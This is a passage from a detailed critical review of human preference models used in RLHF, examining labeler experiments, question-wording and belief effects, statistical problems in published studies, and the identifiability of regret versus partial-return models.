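The two statements are consistent, but the difference between them matters because the researchers hadn't predicted this effect. Two targeted questions and two models allow four comparisons with the control group. If neither question had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time, and below 0.01 about 4% of the time.

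The test may also exaggerate the effect, because it leaves out any pair for which the model gives both groups' answers the same probability. The published test statistic implies that only about 120 pairs remained in the comparison of these two groups under the change-in-expected-return model. At least 230 must have remained under the regret model, even though both comparisons used the same answers.

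Both groups probably gave the same answer on the extra pairs. The researchers picked the best scaling factor for each group separately, and if these factors differ, the model assigns different probabilities to identical answers. For example, if two segments differ in regret by 10, the model gives the better one a 0.62 probability of being chosen with a scaling factor of 0.05, and 0.73 with a factor of 0.1. Part of the significant result may therefore come from the scaling factors rather than from a difference in what people chose. Using one factor for both groups would avoid this.

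The shift, if real, may be less strange than it looks, because regret and change in expected return are still the same quantity with opposite signs when neither van in a pair enters a tunnel. The researchers generated most segments from random moves in the earlier experiments and report no change of method here, so many pairs may have involved no tunnel. On those pairs, a question that brings people's judgments closer to one model's predictions also brings them closer to the other's.

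The wording could also have directly prompted people to judge by regret. They could have read choosing a path "to start with" as choosing a first move before knowing how it would turn out, and so judged the decision. The researchers had intended them to imagine continuing from where the path ended.

The learned policies were again somewhat better than expected from the conformance results. When the algorithm assumed change in expected return, it learned near-optimal driving more often from answers to the "start with" question than from the control group's answers. When it assumed regret, the answers about decision-making worked better than the control group's only with larger training sets, and sometimes worked worse with smaller ones.

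### What survey researchers know about wording

Survey researchers have tested the effects of wording on far more people. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984, randomly chosen parts of the sample have heard different names for the same areas of spending. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. The table shows six of the 11 comparisons:

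| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Difference in "too little" answers, standard minus alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 points |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 points |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 points |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 points |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | +1.0 point |
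| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 points |

The welfare result held across years, with a gap of 38 to 47 points in every survey. AP-NORC (2020), a polling center, reported that in 2014, 62% of Americans said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while only 19% said so about welfare.

The size of the effect seems to depend on how much the new words change what people think about. "Halting the rising crime rate" contains a claim that crime is rising and a promise to stop it, while "law enforcement" contains neither. Dropping "program" from "space exploration program" changes almost nothing. The delivery-grid results fit this pattern, since asking about "immediate outcomes" gave people a new criterion, while asking about "decision-making" may have described the one they were already using.

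Questions that look like exact opposites can also produce inconsistent answers. In a 1941 experiment by Rugg, which *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes, 75% of respondents said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said it should forbid them. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attributed this kind of gap to indifferent people, who support neither forbidding nor allowing something and so answer "no" to both questions. The paper supported this explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

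Similarly, when two paths are nearly equal, a labeler may have no strong preference, and the wording of the question may decide the answer. If so, wording should matter most on nearly equal pairs and least on pairs where one van hits a sheep. Comparing the effect of each question on pairs with small and large differences in regret could test this.

*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* offers another explanation, reporting experiments that suggest people translate similar attitudes into different answers depending on the question's verb. If so, wording changes how people express an opinion without changing the opinion itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same assumption about labelers, whose reward function they aim not to change.

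Wording can also have a deeper effect by influencing which information people take seriously. In three experiments with 655 people, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* found that asking about forbidding something, rather than allowing it, made people less biased toward arguments they already agreed with. Their attitudes then moved further from where they had started. A labeler who answers the same question 50 times could also start to look at the clips differently.

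These surveys are only a loose guide to the delivery game. Their respondents gave opinions on politics, often without a fixed standard, while the labelers had a stated goal and knew the reward for each move, so wording probably matters less in the game. It could matter more for people who compare clips of a robot using only their own idea of good behavior.

The same words can also mean different things to different people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the problems that behavioral scientists have long documented, along with people forming preferences on the spot from cues in their surroundings. In the delivery game, one labeler might take "immediate outcomes" to mean the money collected, and another the van's new position. Asking subjects afterward what they thought the question meant would be an easy way to find out.

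## Telling labelers what the agent can do

A labeler who judges a segment by where it leads has to imagine what the agent will do next. The regret model assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after each step. A labeler who expects the agent to make mistakes may imagine a worse outcome and prefer a different segment, even with the same reward function.

### A path beside a cliff

Suppose a car at a fork can reach its goal in six moves along the edge of a cliff or in ten moves on a safe road. The reward is -1 for each move, +50 for reaching the goal, and -50 for going over the cliff, which ends the task. Segment A shows one successful move onto the cliff path, and segment B shows one onto the safe road. After either segment, the car stays on that route.

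A perfect car always arrives, but a clumsy car slips on 10% of its later moves. On the safe road a slip only wastes the move. Beside the cliff it sends the car over the edge, so a clumsy car there has a 59% chance of surviving its five remaining moves.

| | Segment A (cliff) | Segment B (safe road) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 |
| Expected reward afterward, perfect car | 45 | 41 |
| Total, perfect car | 44 | 40 |
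| Expected reward afterward, clumsy car | 5 | 40 |
| Total, clumsy car | 4 | 39 |

Regret is 0 for A and 4 for B, so the regret model gives A a probability of 0.98. A labeler who expects the car to slip would see B as 35 points better. Even a 1% slip rate makes the safe road the better choice.

The regret model leaves out only the danger that comes from the agent's own mistakes. If the cliff path were icy and every driver slipped on it, the optimal state values would include that risk, and regret would favor B too.

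### A preference model that includes expectations

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use a similar cliff example to introduce a belief-based preference model. It replaces the best possible behavior with the behavior that the labeler expects from the agent after training:

believed advantage of an action = expected return from taking it and then acting as the labeler expects − expected return from acting as the labeler expects from the start

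P(A preferred to B) = logistic(believed advantage of A − believed advantage of B)

The believed advantage of a segment is the sum of the believed advantages of its steps. (The full formula also includes a scaling factor and discounts later steps.) If the labeler expects perfect behavior, the believed advantage is the negative of regret, so the two models are the same. Otherwise an action can score above zero, because it can be better than the labeler expected from this agent.

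The model doesn't specify which behavior people imagine. Dandekar and colleagues suggest it could be the agent's current behavior, the behavior of similar agents they have seen, or a guess at the best such an agent could achieve.

They also ask what labelers ought to believe about the agent's abilities. For a fixed set of pairs, they define the ideal belief as one that leads to the labels that train the best possible policy. If labels are unlimited and free of error, and the agent can carry out any policy, labelers should assume a perfect agent. If the agent will always slip, labelers should judge by the best that a slipping agent can do. The ideal belief is a theoretical reference point, and the researchers don't propose calculating it in practice.

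### How much a mistaken belief can cost

Suppose a labeler's belief differs from the ideal one by an amount δ, in the value of a single action in a single state. Dandekar and colleagues prove that

loss in expected return ≤ δ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. The theorem covers one-step segments, labels without random errors, and a policy that stores a separate action for each state and respects every label.

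Under these conditions, the trained agent picks the action that the labeler values most in each state. An error of δ can make a worse action look best only if that action is at most δ worse, so the agent loses at most δ on each visit to the state. The discounted number of visits can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

In the cliff example, if the car is clumsy but the labeler values the cliff path at 44 instead of 4, the error is 40. The car then takes the cliff path and loses 39 − 4 = 35. The car reaches the fork only once, so the loss can't exceed 40. The general formula is much looser because it also covers an agent that returns to the same state at every step. With γ = 0.99, it permits a loss of 100 times δ. An appendix gives a tighter version that weights each error by how often the agent visits the state.

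The proof also assumes that the values in the ideal belief are the true values under the trained policy. The definition doesn't guarantee this, since a belief could rank every action correctly while greatly understating the differences between them. A tiny error could then reverse a label and cause a large loss.

When there are several errors, the paper replaces δ with the largest of them. This seems to miss the case where two actions are worth 10 and 0 but the labeler values them at 4 and 5. The errors are 6 and 5, but choosing the wrong action loses 10, more than the largest error.

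The theorem is therefore best read as a reason to expect small mistakes about the agent to do limited harm in simple tasks. It doesn't extend to neural networks, where a wrong label in one state can change behavior in others.

### Should labelers assume a perfect agent?

Dandekar and colleagues tested this question in simulation, on a 7 by 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent took a random action on a fixed share of its moves. A computer labeled pairs drawn from 100 random trajectories. It used the belief-based model and assumed a share of random moves that might or might not match the true one. The agent then learned through contrastive preference learning, which derives a policy directly from comparisons under the regret model.

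The table shows the average return after training:

| Labeler's belief about random moves | Agent actually makes 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfect agent) | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, for which assuming perfection worked better. Assuming perfection was therefore best for two agents but harmed the other two, which learned to walk too close to the cliffs.

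Overestimating the agent also did fairly little harm on this grid, and much less than underestimating it. Wrongly assuming the agent was perfect led to a loss of 0.37 points at 30% random moves, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and 1.09 points at 50%. Assuming that a perfect agent was clumsy led to a loss of between 4.4 and 6.2 points.

Returns did not fall steadily as beliefs moved further from the truth. For the perfect agent, a belief of 50% gave a higher return than a belief of 30%. The results show that beliefs can greatly affect returns, but they don't support a rule that the most accurate belief is always best. Because the computer followed the belief-based model exactly, the results also can't show whether people follow it.

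### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's choices depend on their beliefs about the agent, using videos from CARLA, a driving simulator. They randomly assigned subjects to three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. Another first watched a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing into obstacles. The control group saw neither video.

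The researchers told all the subjects that their answers would help improve a self-driving car. They said this so that subjects would think about how a learning agent might behave, instead of just rating the clips. The two groups that watched a video also wrote down which skills the car should learn.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, one car overtook a slow vehicle and the other stayed behind it. Overtaking got the car further, but it is a worse choice for a car that might swerve when returning to its lane. Subjects rated how strongly they preferred one clip and how confident they were, and gave their reasons.

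The study began with 259 people. The researchers removed anyone who failed the attention checks, which asked subjects to compare normal driving with a crash and with running a red light. To pass, subjects had to strongly prefer the normal driving and report extreme confidence. This left 146 people, and the researchers randomly dropped eight more to give each group 46.

They averaged each person's ratings, using only the answers given with extremely high confidence. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks for differences among several groups without assuming a particular distribution, gave p = 0.033. They then compared the groups in pairs, with a correction for making three comparisons:

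| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Crash video against safe video | 0.015 |
| Crash video against no video | 0.229 |
| Safe video against no video | 0.847 |

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video did. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which the researchers call small. If we draw one person at random from each group and ignore ties, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious ratings about 66% of the time.

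This is reasonable evidence that what people see of an agent beforehand can change their preferences between the same clips. But neither video group differed significantly from the control group, so the study doesn't establish how far either video moved people from their usual judgments.

The confidence filter is a weakness because a video could affect how confident people feel as well as what they prefer. The researchers defend the filter as a way to remove rushed answers and expect a less conservative analysis to strengthen the result. They don't report the test on all the answers, which would have been a simple check.

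It is also unclear whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. The researchers' evidence that they did comes from GPT-4, a language model, which rated the safety concerns in people's written comments. Comments from the group that saw the crash received lower safety ratings. But people who have just watched a crash would probably write about safety regardless of what they expected the car to do in later clips.

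The crash may instead have reminded people how bad accidents are, and so made them value caution more whoever was driving. That would change their reward function, which the belief-based model holds fixed. People unwilling to ride in a self-driving car also came disproportionately from the crash group. The crash may have changed their attitude toward such cars in general, or the groups may have differed before the study. Showing another group the same crash by a different car would help separate these explanations.

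The researchers didn't compare how well the belief-based model and the regret model predict people's choices. They also didn't train an agent on the human labels, so the evidence that better beliefs lead to better policies comes only from the grid simulation.

### What to show labelers

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about an agent's known limits, such as a wide turning circle, or showing them videos of its current behavior at intervals during training. The videos are easy to provide because the system already runs the agent to produce clips.

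But the current agent may not show what the trained agent will be able to do. Early in training it may crash constantly, and labelers who see this could conclude that it will never manage the cliff path. Under the paper's definition, they should judge by what the agent can become, and in the grid simulation underestimating the agent was a worse mistake than overestimating it. Labelers may need to see how quickly the agent is improving as well as how it behaves now.

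### Letting the algorithm allow for mistaken beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, take a different approach. They leave the labeler's beliefs alone and try to separate them from the labeler's goals during learning. In their model, people compare segments by bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the labeler's own estimate of the reward still to come

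P(A preferred to B) = logistic(bootstrapped return of A − bootstrapped return of B)

Bootstrapped return resembles the expected-return rule from the delivery-grid study, but it uses the labeler's belief about the end state's value, which may be wrong, instead of the optimal value.

In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot moving to the left edge of a grid. In the other, the robot incurs twice the penalty but gets closer to the treasure by the ordinary route. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right will prefer the first clip. An algorithm that assumes people judge clips by regret, and that uses the real map, may infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

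An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions to the choices, one for the reward of each step and one for the estimated future reward from each end state. It can then attribute the choice to a high estimate at the left edge. It keeps the reward function, discards the estimates, and plans with its own knowledge of the map. In the cliff example, the algorithm could correct for a labeler who wrongly thinks a perfect car is clumsy. It would learn that the labeler expected the cliff path to end badly, not that the labeler dislikes cliffs.

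Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two assumptions. First, some reward function describes which long-run futures the person prefers. Second, the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. They must imagine both futures using the same fixed picture of the agent and the world, in which a segment affects later events only temporarily. Any reward function and estimates that explain all the person's choices then also rank the long-run futures correctly.

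They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One understood the walls, and the other believed the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50 choices per session, that would take a human labeler 300 sessions. Pairs that end in the same state speed up learning because the estimates cancel out.

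The method also depends on people choosing by bootstrapped return. It still works if they choose by partial return, which is the special case where every estimate is zero. But Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs about the environment, an algorithm using bootstrapped return can learn the wrong reward function too, because the mistake is part of the score for each step.

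### Whether human data support bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy collected no human choices. They cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned reward functions gave credit for behavior that usually comes before high reward. This is weak support, because a computer generated the labels used to train those functions.

The delivery-grid study offers better but still indirect support. Its subjects gave the value of the end state nearly the same weight as the money collected, as bootstrapped return predicts. But they also gave some weight to the starting state, which bootstrapped return leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy mention a term for the starting state as a possible extension. The study calculated all state values assuming perfect driving and did not measure what subjects expected the van to do.

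The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues is also consistent with bootstrapped return, since a crash video could lower people's estimates of the return that follows a risky maneuver, so the study can't distinguish this model from the belief-based one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return to future work in their 2026 paper.

Other recent work is mostly theoretical. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) label each segment with the policy that produced it and use that policy to calculate the segment's regret. In the cliff example, segments from the clumsy car would have regrets of 44 − 4 = 40 for the cliff and 44 − 39 = 5 for the safe road. These regrets match people's judgments only if people know how clumsy the car is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the bootstrapped-return formula. *A Regret Minimization Framework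 on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people compare a response with better alternatives they imagine.

*SP3O* models labelers as estimating the future with limited error. This error matters less in longer segments because it applies to more distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error keeps 96% of its size in a five-step segment and 61% in a 50-step one. But labelers can make fewer comparisons in the same viewing time when segments are longer, so the best length is neither very short nor very long. The robot experiments didn't test systematically mistaken beliefs, because the simulated labelers based their estimates on what the agent actually went on to do.

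No follow-up from late 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the driving study or fitted bootstrapped return to human choices.

### What a good fit for regret means

Subjects in the delivery game had good reason to expect competent driving, because the van always moved as directed and they had just driven it themselves. If they judged clips by the belief-based model and expected good driving, their choices would match choices based on regret. The regret model's good fit may therefore partly reflect what they believed about the van, and the model might fit less well if the same people judged a robot that often falls over.

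The fitted weights have the same ambiguity. If a labeler expects the van to take twice as many moves as necessary, each extra cell between the van and the destination lowers the labeler's estimate by 2 instead of 1. If this person also gives the future only half the weight of the money already collected, the two effects cancel, and the choices look like those of someone who expects perfect driving and gives the future full weight. Expecting extra moves can't explain why the starting state counted for about half as much as the end state, because it would affect both equally.

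Researchers could separate beliefs from judgment by showing everyone the same delivery clips and telling some subjects that an unreliable driver will take over when each clip ends. Because the rewards are known, they could calculate state values for the unreliable driver and check whether people's choices follow those values or those for an optimal driver.

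## How far the experiments can be trusted

Some weaknesses affect only one experiment, such as the uneven mix of pairs in the display study or the changed question in the training study. Others affect most of the work by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

### Many answers from few people

In the training study, each group's roughly 500 answers came from only ten people. The researchers' tests treat these answers as independent, but one person's answers tend to be alike. Someone who underestimates the cost of brick, for example, may make the same mistake on every pair that includes it. A fiftieth answer from that person adds less information than a first answer from someone new.

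Statisticians estimate the loss of information with two formulas:

design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × within-person correlation

effective number of answers = actual number of answers ÷ design effect

The within-person correlation is 0 if one answer doesn't help predict whether the same person's other answers match the rule, and 1 if each person's answers either all match the rule or all fail to. With 50 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 500 answers carry about as much information as 145 independent ones.

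The paper doesn't report the correlation, so 0.05 is only an illustration, but it isn't extreme. If people match a rule in 70% of their choices on average, a correlation of 0.05 means individual rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

A test that counts all 500 answers as independent makes chance differences look significant. Under these assumptions, with a threshold of 0.05, it would find a significant difference between two groups about 29% of the time even if the lesson had no effect. Showing every group the same pairs doesn't solve this, because it removes differences between pairs but not between people.

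Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the number 500 by dividing the display study's data into sets of various sizes and looking for the smallest size at which the target model always made the influenced group's choices at least 100 times as likely as the control group's. But those sets mixed answers from about 40 people or more. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, 500 answers from 40 people carry about as much information as 320 independent ones, more than twice as much as 500 answers from ten people.

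A simple alternative is to compare people. Each set of 50 pairs in the training study went to one person in every group, which gives ten matched comparisons. If the trained person followed the rule more often in all ten, a sign test would give p = 0.002. Nine out of ten would give 0.02, and eight would give 0.11. The data are public, so anyone could run this test if the files show which answers came from the same person.

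### Who was excluded

The researchers excluded many people, and not evenly across groups:

| Experiment | Group | Excluded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, delivery game | Control | 9 of 19 | 47% |
| Training, delivery game | Partial return | 9 of 19 | 47% |
| Training, delivery game | Regret | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Question wording | Control | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 of 18 | 50% |
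| Question wording | Regret | 13 of 22 | 59% |

They lost the count for the display study and give none for the space game or the tunnel grid.

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but exclusions after the lesson can undo this. In the training study, only about half the people assigned to the control group remained after exclusions, compared with nearly everyone in the regret group. If the regret lesson helped weaker subjects pass the quiz, the regret group includes people whom the researchers would have excluded from the control group, and the comparison could understate the lesson's effect. If the regret group happened to get more attentive people, the comparison could overstate the effect. The difference between 1 of 11 and 9 of 19 is also only borderline significant (p is about 0.05 by Fisher's exact test), so chance could plausibly explain it.

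The researchers also had some freedom in choosing whom to exclude. They picked the passing score, which was 3.5 out of 6 in the training and wording studies, by looking at a histogram of the scores. They wanted to balance a high standard of comprehension against keeping enough data. They don't report whether other cutoffs would change the results.

The sheep rule excludes people based on the same answers that the study measures. Preferring a collision contradicts both models, so removing people who did so probably makes every group look more consistent with both.

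Some filtering makes sense because the researchers score people's choices against the taught rewards, which means little for someone who never learned them. But the results then describe only people who pass such a filter. In the wording study, the researchers had to recruit more than twice as many people as they kept. A company that used every labeler's answers might see smaller effects.

### P-values that do not match the counts

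After partial-return training, 86.3% of choices in the space game matched partial return, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report p = 0.049 for this difference, from Fisher's exact test on counts of matching and non-matching choices. With about 500 answers per group, that test should give a p-value of roughly 10⁻²⁰. A difference of this size would give about 0.05 if each group had only 25 answers.

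Other reported values also don't match the published percentages and dataset sizes. The next table compares them with approximate values recomputed from those figures, assuming 500 answers per group for the space game. The last column allows for a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person.

| Comparison with control | Change in matching choices | Reported p | Recomputed from counts | Allowing for correlation |
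|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-return lesson, delivery game | 53.7% to 75.5% | 0.0012 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| Regret lesson, delivery game | 68.8% to 75.4% | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Partial-return lesson, space game | 60.0% to 86.3% | 0.049 | 10⁻²⁰ | Below 0.001 |
| "Immediate outcomes" question | 54.8% to 65.2% | 0.0157 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Three of the four reported values are too large for the counts, and the one for the regret lesson is too small. The paper's summary table adds to the confusion by marking the space-game result as p < 0.01. It also lists the accuracy tests outside the display study as Wilcoxon tests, while the appendix describes them as Fisher's exact tests. The paper doesn't give enough detail to explain these mismatches.

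The large effects of partial-return training remain clear after allowing for repeated answers from the same people. The regret lesson's gain of 6.6 points does not, and the effect of the "immediate outcomes" question becomes uncertain. The researchers' main tests use the likelihood of each choice instead of simple matches, but they also treat answers as independent, so their p-values are probably too small.

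### Learning the rule or learning the game

The interventions might have improved people's understanding of the game's rewards without changing how they compare segments. For example, a subject who practices adding up scores could better remember that brick lowers the score by 2.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their quiz had already removed people who didn't understand the rewards. But in the training and wording studies, none of the six quiz questions was about the size of a reward. For example, subjects had to know that hitting a sheep ends the episode with a penalty, but not that this penalty is 50 times the penalty for an ordinary move. People who passed could still have had a lot to learn about the sizes of the rewards.

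Their other reply is that no group fits best under both preference models. That holds for the three experiments they cite, which tested display, training in the delivery game, and question wording on the ordinary grid. But on the tunnel grid, the group asked which path they would "prefer to start with" had the lowest loss under both models tested there. That group had received the same lesson as the others, so chance differences between people or closer attention could explain the pattern.

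The argument also sets the bar too low, because a group can understand the rewards better without coming first under both models. It is more informative to compare each group with its control group. Better understanding should improve the fit to both models, while a switch to one rule should often worsen the fit to the other. The published loss curves rank the groups as follows:

| Intervention | Fit to partial return, compared with control | Fit to regret, compared with control |
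|---|---|---|
| Partial-return lesson, delivery game | Better | Worse |
| Partial-return lesson, space game | Better | Worse |
| "Immediate outcomes" question | Better | Worse |
| Regret lesson, delivery game | Better | Better |
| Regret lesson, space game | Worse | Worse |
| "Decision-making" question, ordinary grid | Better | Slightly better |

All three attempts to move people toward partial return produced the pattern expected if people changed the rule they use to compare segments. None of the attempts to move people toward regret produced that pattern, so their effects could reflect changes in understanding or attention.

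This doesn't rule out a shift toward regret. The two models agree on many pairs, so people who follow regret more carefully can also match partial return more often. Some of the differences in the table are also small. To separate the explanations, the researchers could have a control group practice with the rewards for the same length of time without teaching it a rule for choosing. They could also ask everyone at the end how much each event is worth.

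### Doing what the researchers seem to want

Subjects may also guess what a study is meant to show and try to help, which researchers call an experimenter demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) trace the concern to a 1962 paper by Orne, who described subjects trying to be "good subjects". They explain that the effect seems especially likely on Mechanical Turk because workers have often taken part in many studies and need high approval ratings to qualify for new ones. The display study required a rating of at least 99%.

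Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people change their answers to match what researchers expect. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, some of them on Mechanical Turk, and told randomly chosen respondents what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the experiments' results. When respondents were also paid for answers that fit the hypothesis, there was sometimes a detectable effect.

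Other evidence is more mixed. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* also found no evidence of such effects among 2,254 people. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found that explicit cues moved answers toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though the effects varied widely. A World Bank blog post, *more experimenter demand effects*, describes experiments in which strong cues moved answers by 0.6 standard deviations on average.

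In the delivery-game experiments, the new questions were a weak cue, since each group saw only one question and had no hint of the comparison. The on-screen numbers in the display study were a stronger cue, because many subjects could reasonably have taken them as a hint. Subjects could also act on that hint more easily than a survey respondent could change a political opinion.

In the training study, the cue was the intervention itself. A team using this method would want people to comply, so their compliance doesn't invalidate the result. But the result doesn't show whether people would keep following the rule in a long labeling job with nobody correcting them.

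Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't discuss demand effects in their experiments. They do cite research on a related problem, in which people who believe their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the behavior they want.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, an overview of these effects in economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them. If doubts remain, it recommends estimating bounds on how much demand could have changed the results. In the delivery game, the researchers could tell some untrained subjects, in one sentence, which rule the researchers hope to see, and measure how much the subjects' choices change. If that sentence changed choices as much as the lesson does, the lesson would be teaching people little beyond what the researchers wanted.

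### Rewards that belonged to someone else

Every subject in the delivery and space games judged clips by a reward function the researchers wrote. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that they taught subjects the rewards to make it possible to analyze the choices.

Because of this design, the experiments never measured anyone's own values. The researchers say they aim to change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. But the subjects' rewards came from a list of prices, and nobody checked whether the lesson changed what they cared about. Someone comparing videos of a home robot may have only a vague idea of how much a broken cup matters relative to a slow delivery. Teaching this person to choose by partial return could change that idea, and the grid experiments would not reveal the change.

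Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often give answers without having a real opinion, and that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training AI. The delivery game largely avoids this problem by giving people a stated goal and a price for everything, so its results are least informative about value judgments, where labelers' answers are most likely to be unstable.

Teaching everyone the same rewards also hides disagreement between people. Researchers can pool ten people's answers in the game because all ten are supposed to want the same thing, but Knox and colleagues call the assumption that different people's preferences can simply be combined "convenient-but-flawed". They collected no demographic information, so they can't say which population their subjects represent.

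A study of people's own values would need a check that doesn't depend on the rule they follow. Comparisons of complete trips from the same starting point could serve as that check, since partial return and regret rank such trips the same way when there are no chance events. Researchers could train people on short clips, learn a reward function from their answers, and test whether it predicts which complete trips the same people prefer. A control group would show whether the training had changed those preferences too.

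The experiments were also limited in scale, since the clips lasted at most three moves and the learned reward functions had only a handful of weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step.

### No independent replication found

A short search of work from 2025 onward found no independent replication or published critique of either the delivery-grid study or the experiments on influencing labelers. A longer search might find one. Later papers use the results without retesting them on people. *SP3O*, for example, cites Knox and colleagues as a challenge to the partial-return model and then builds a new model.

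The evidence comes largely from one team. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Booth and Stone co-wrote both papers, and most of the experiments use the same delivery map. The control groups in the training and wording studies provide a partial replication, because the choices of new participants, recruited through a different website, again matched regret more often than partial return. But these participants learned the game from similar materials and passed similar filters, so a flaw in the shared design could affect all of these results.

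## Whether steering labelers is a legitimate fix

When labelers and an algorithm follow different rules, a team can change the algorithm or change how the labelers answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for changing how labelers answer. First, no preference model matches people's choices exactly, because people differ from one another and respond to influences that are hard to model. Second, even a team that could describe perfectly how people choose might want them to follow another rule, if that rule allowed simpler algorithms, needed fewer comparisons or came with better guarantees about what an algorithm can learn.

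The researchers' case for steering labelers depends on a distinction between what people value and how they express it. A shopper can say which of two coats is cheaper, and then which is better value, without any change in taste. Similarly, the researchers want to change the question labelers answer about their reward function without changing the function itself.

### What people's choices can reveal

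In a 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues asked which rule a designer should want people to follow, setting aside whether people could be made to follow it. They compared the rules by identifiability. Suppose an algorithm could learn from unlimited choices between every possible pair of segments of a given length, all made by the same rule. The rule is identifiable if every reward function that best explains those choices has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

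In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. A loss is worth -10 in both versions of the example, while a win is worth 11 in one and 9 in the other.

| | Win pays 11 | Win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the gamble | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | Gamble | Play safe |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
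| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tie, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tie |

An algorithm can't learn whether to gamble from people who always choose the higher partial return, because they give the same answers in both versions. People who judge by regret compare the decisions, so their answers differ between the versions. Judging by change in expected return fails in the same way as judging by partial return, since it also ranks a win above the safe option whatever the size of the win.

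Knox and colleagues connect this to utility theory in economics. A person's ranking of outcomes shows which ones they prefer but not how strongly, and decisions about risky actions depend on the strength of those preferences.

The example assumes that people never make mistakes. If they instead choose with logistic noise, their error rates supply the missing information. With a scaling factor of 0.1, people would choose a win of 11 over the safe option 75.0% of the time, and the safe option over the loss 73.1% of the time. If the win were 9, the first figure would drop to 71.1%. The gamble is therefore worth taking when the first percentage is higher than the second. But telling 75.0% from 73.1% with any confidence would take roughly 4,000 answers to each comparison, and the method works only if people's mistakes closely follow the assumed formula.

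Partial return can also fail when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a reward of -10 or take a detour of two moves. If each move of the detour gives -4, the detour is better, and if each gives -6, the direct exit is better. Someone who compares single moves by partial return always ranks the direct exit last, so their answers are the same in both cases. Longer clips would solve this problem, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar one for any fixed clip length. The constant-shift problem from the delivery-grid study is another failure of identifiability, and noise in people's choices doesn't fix it.

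The regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. Zero is the lowest possible regret, so these segments tie with one another and are preferred to all others. Because the data include every segment, the algorithm can find the top-ranked ones and read off the optimal actions in each state. Any reward function that explains the choices must rank the same segments highest, so it must have the same optimal policies.

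The proof also shows that the information comes from the labelers, who already know the best actions. To judge the gamble by regret, a labeler has to work out that the risky option is worth 0.5 on average, whereas judging by partial return only requires seeing that winning is better than getting nothing. Steering people toward regret therefore requires them to do more of the planning, and the guarantee is less useful if they plan badly.

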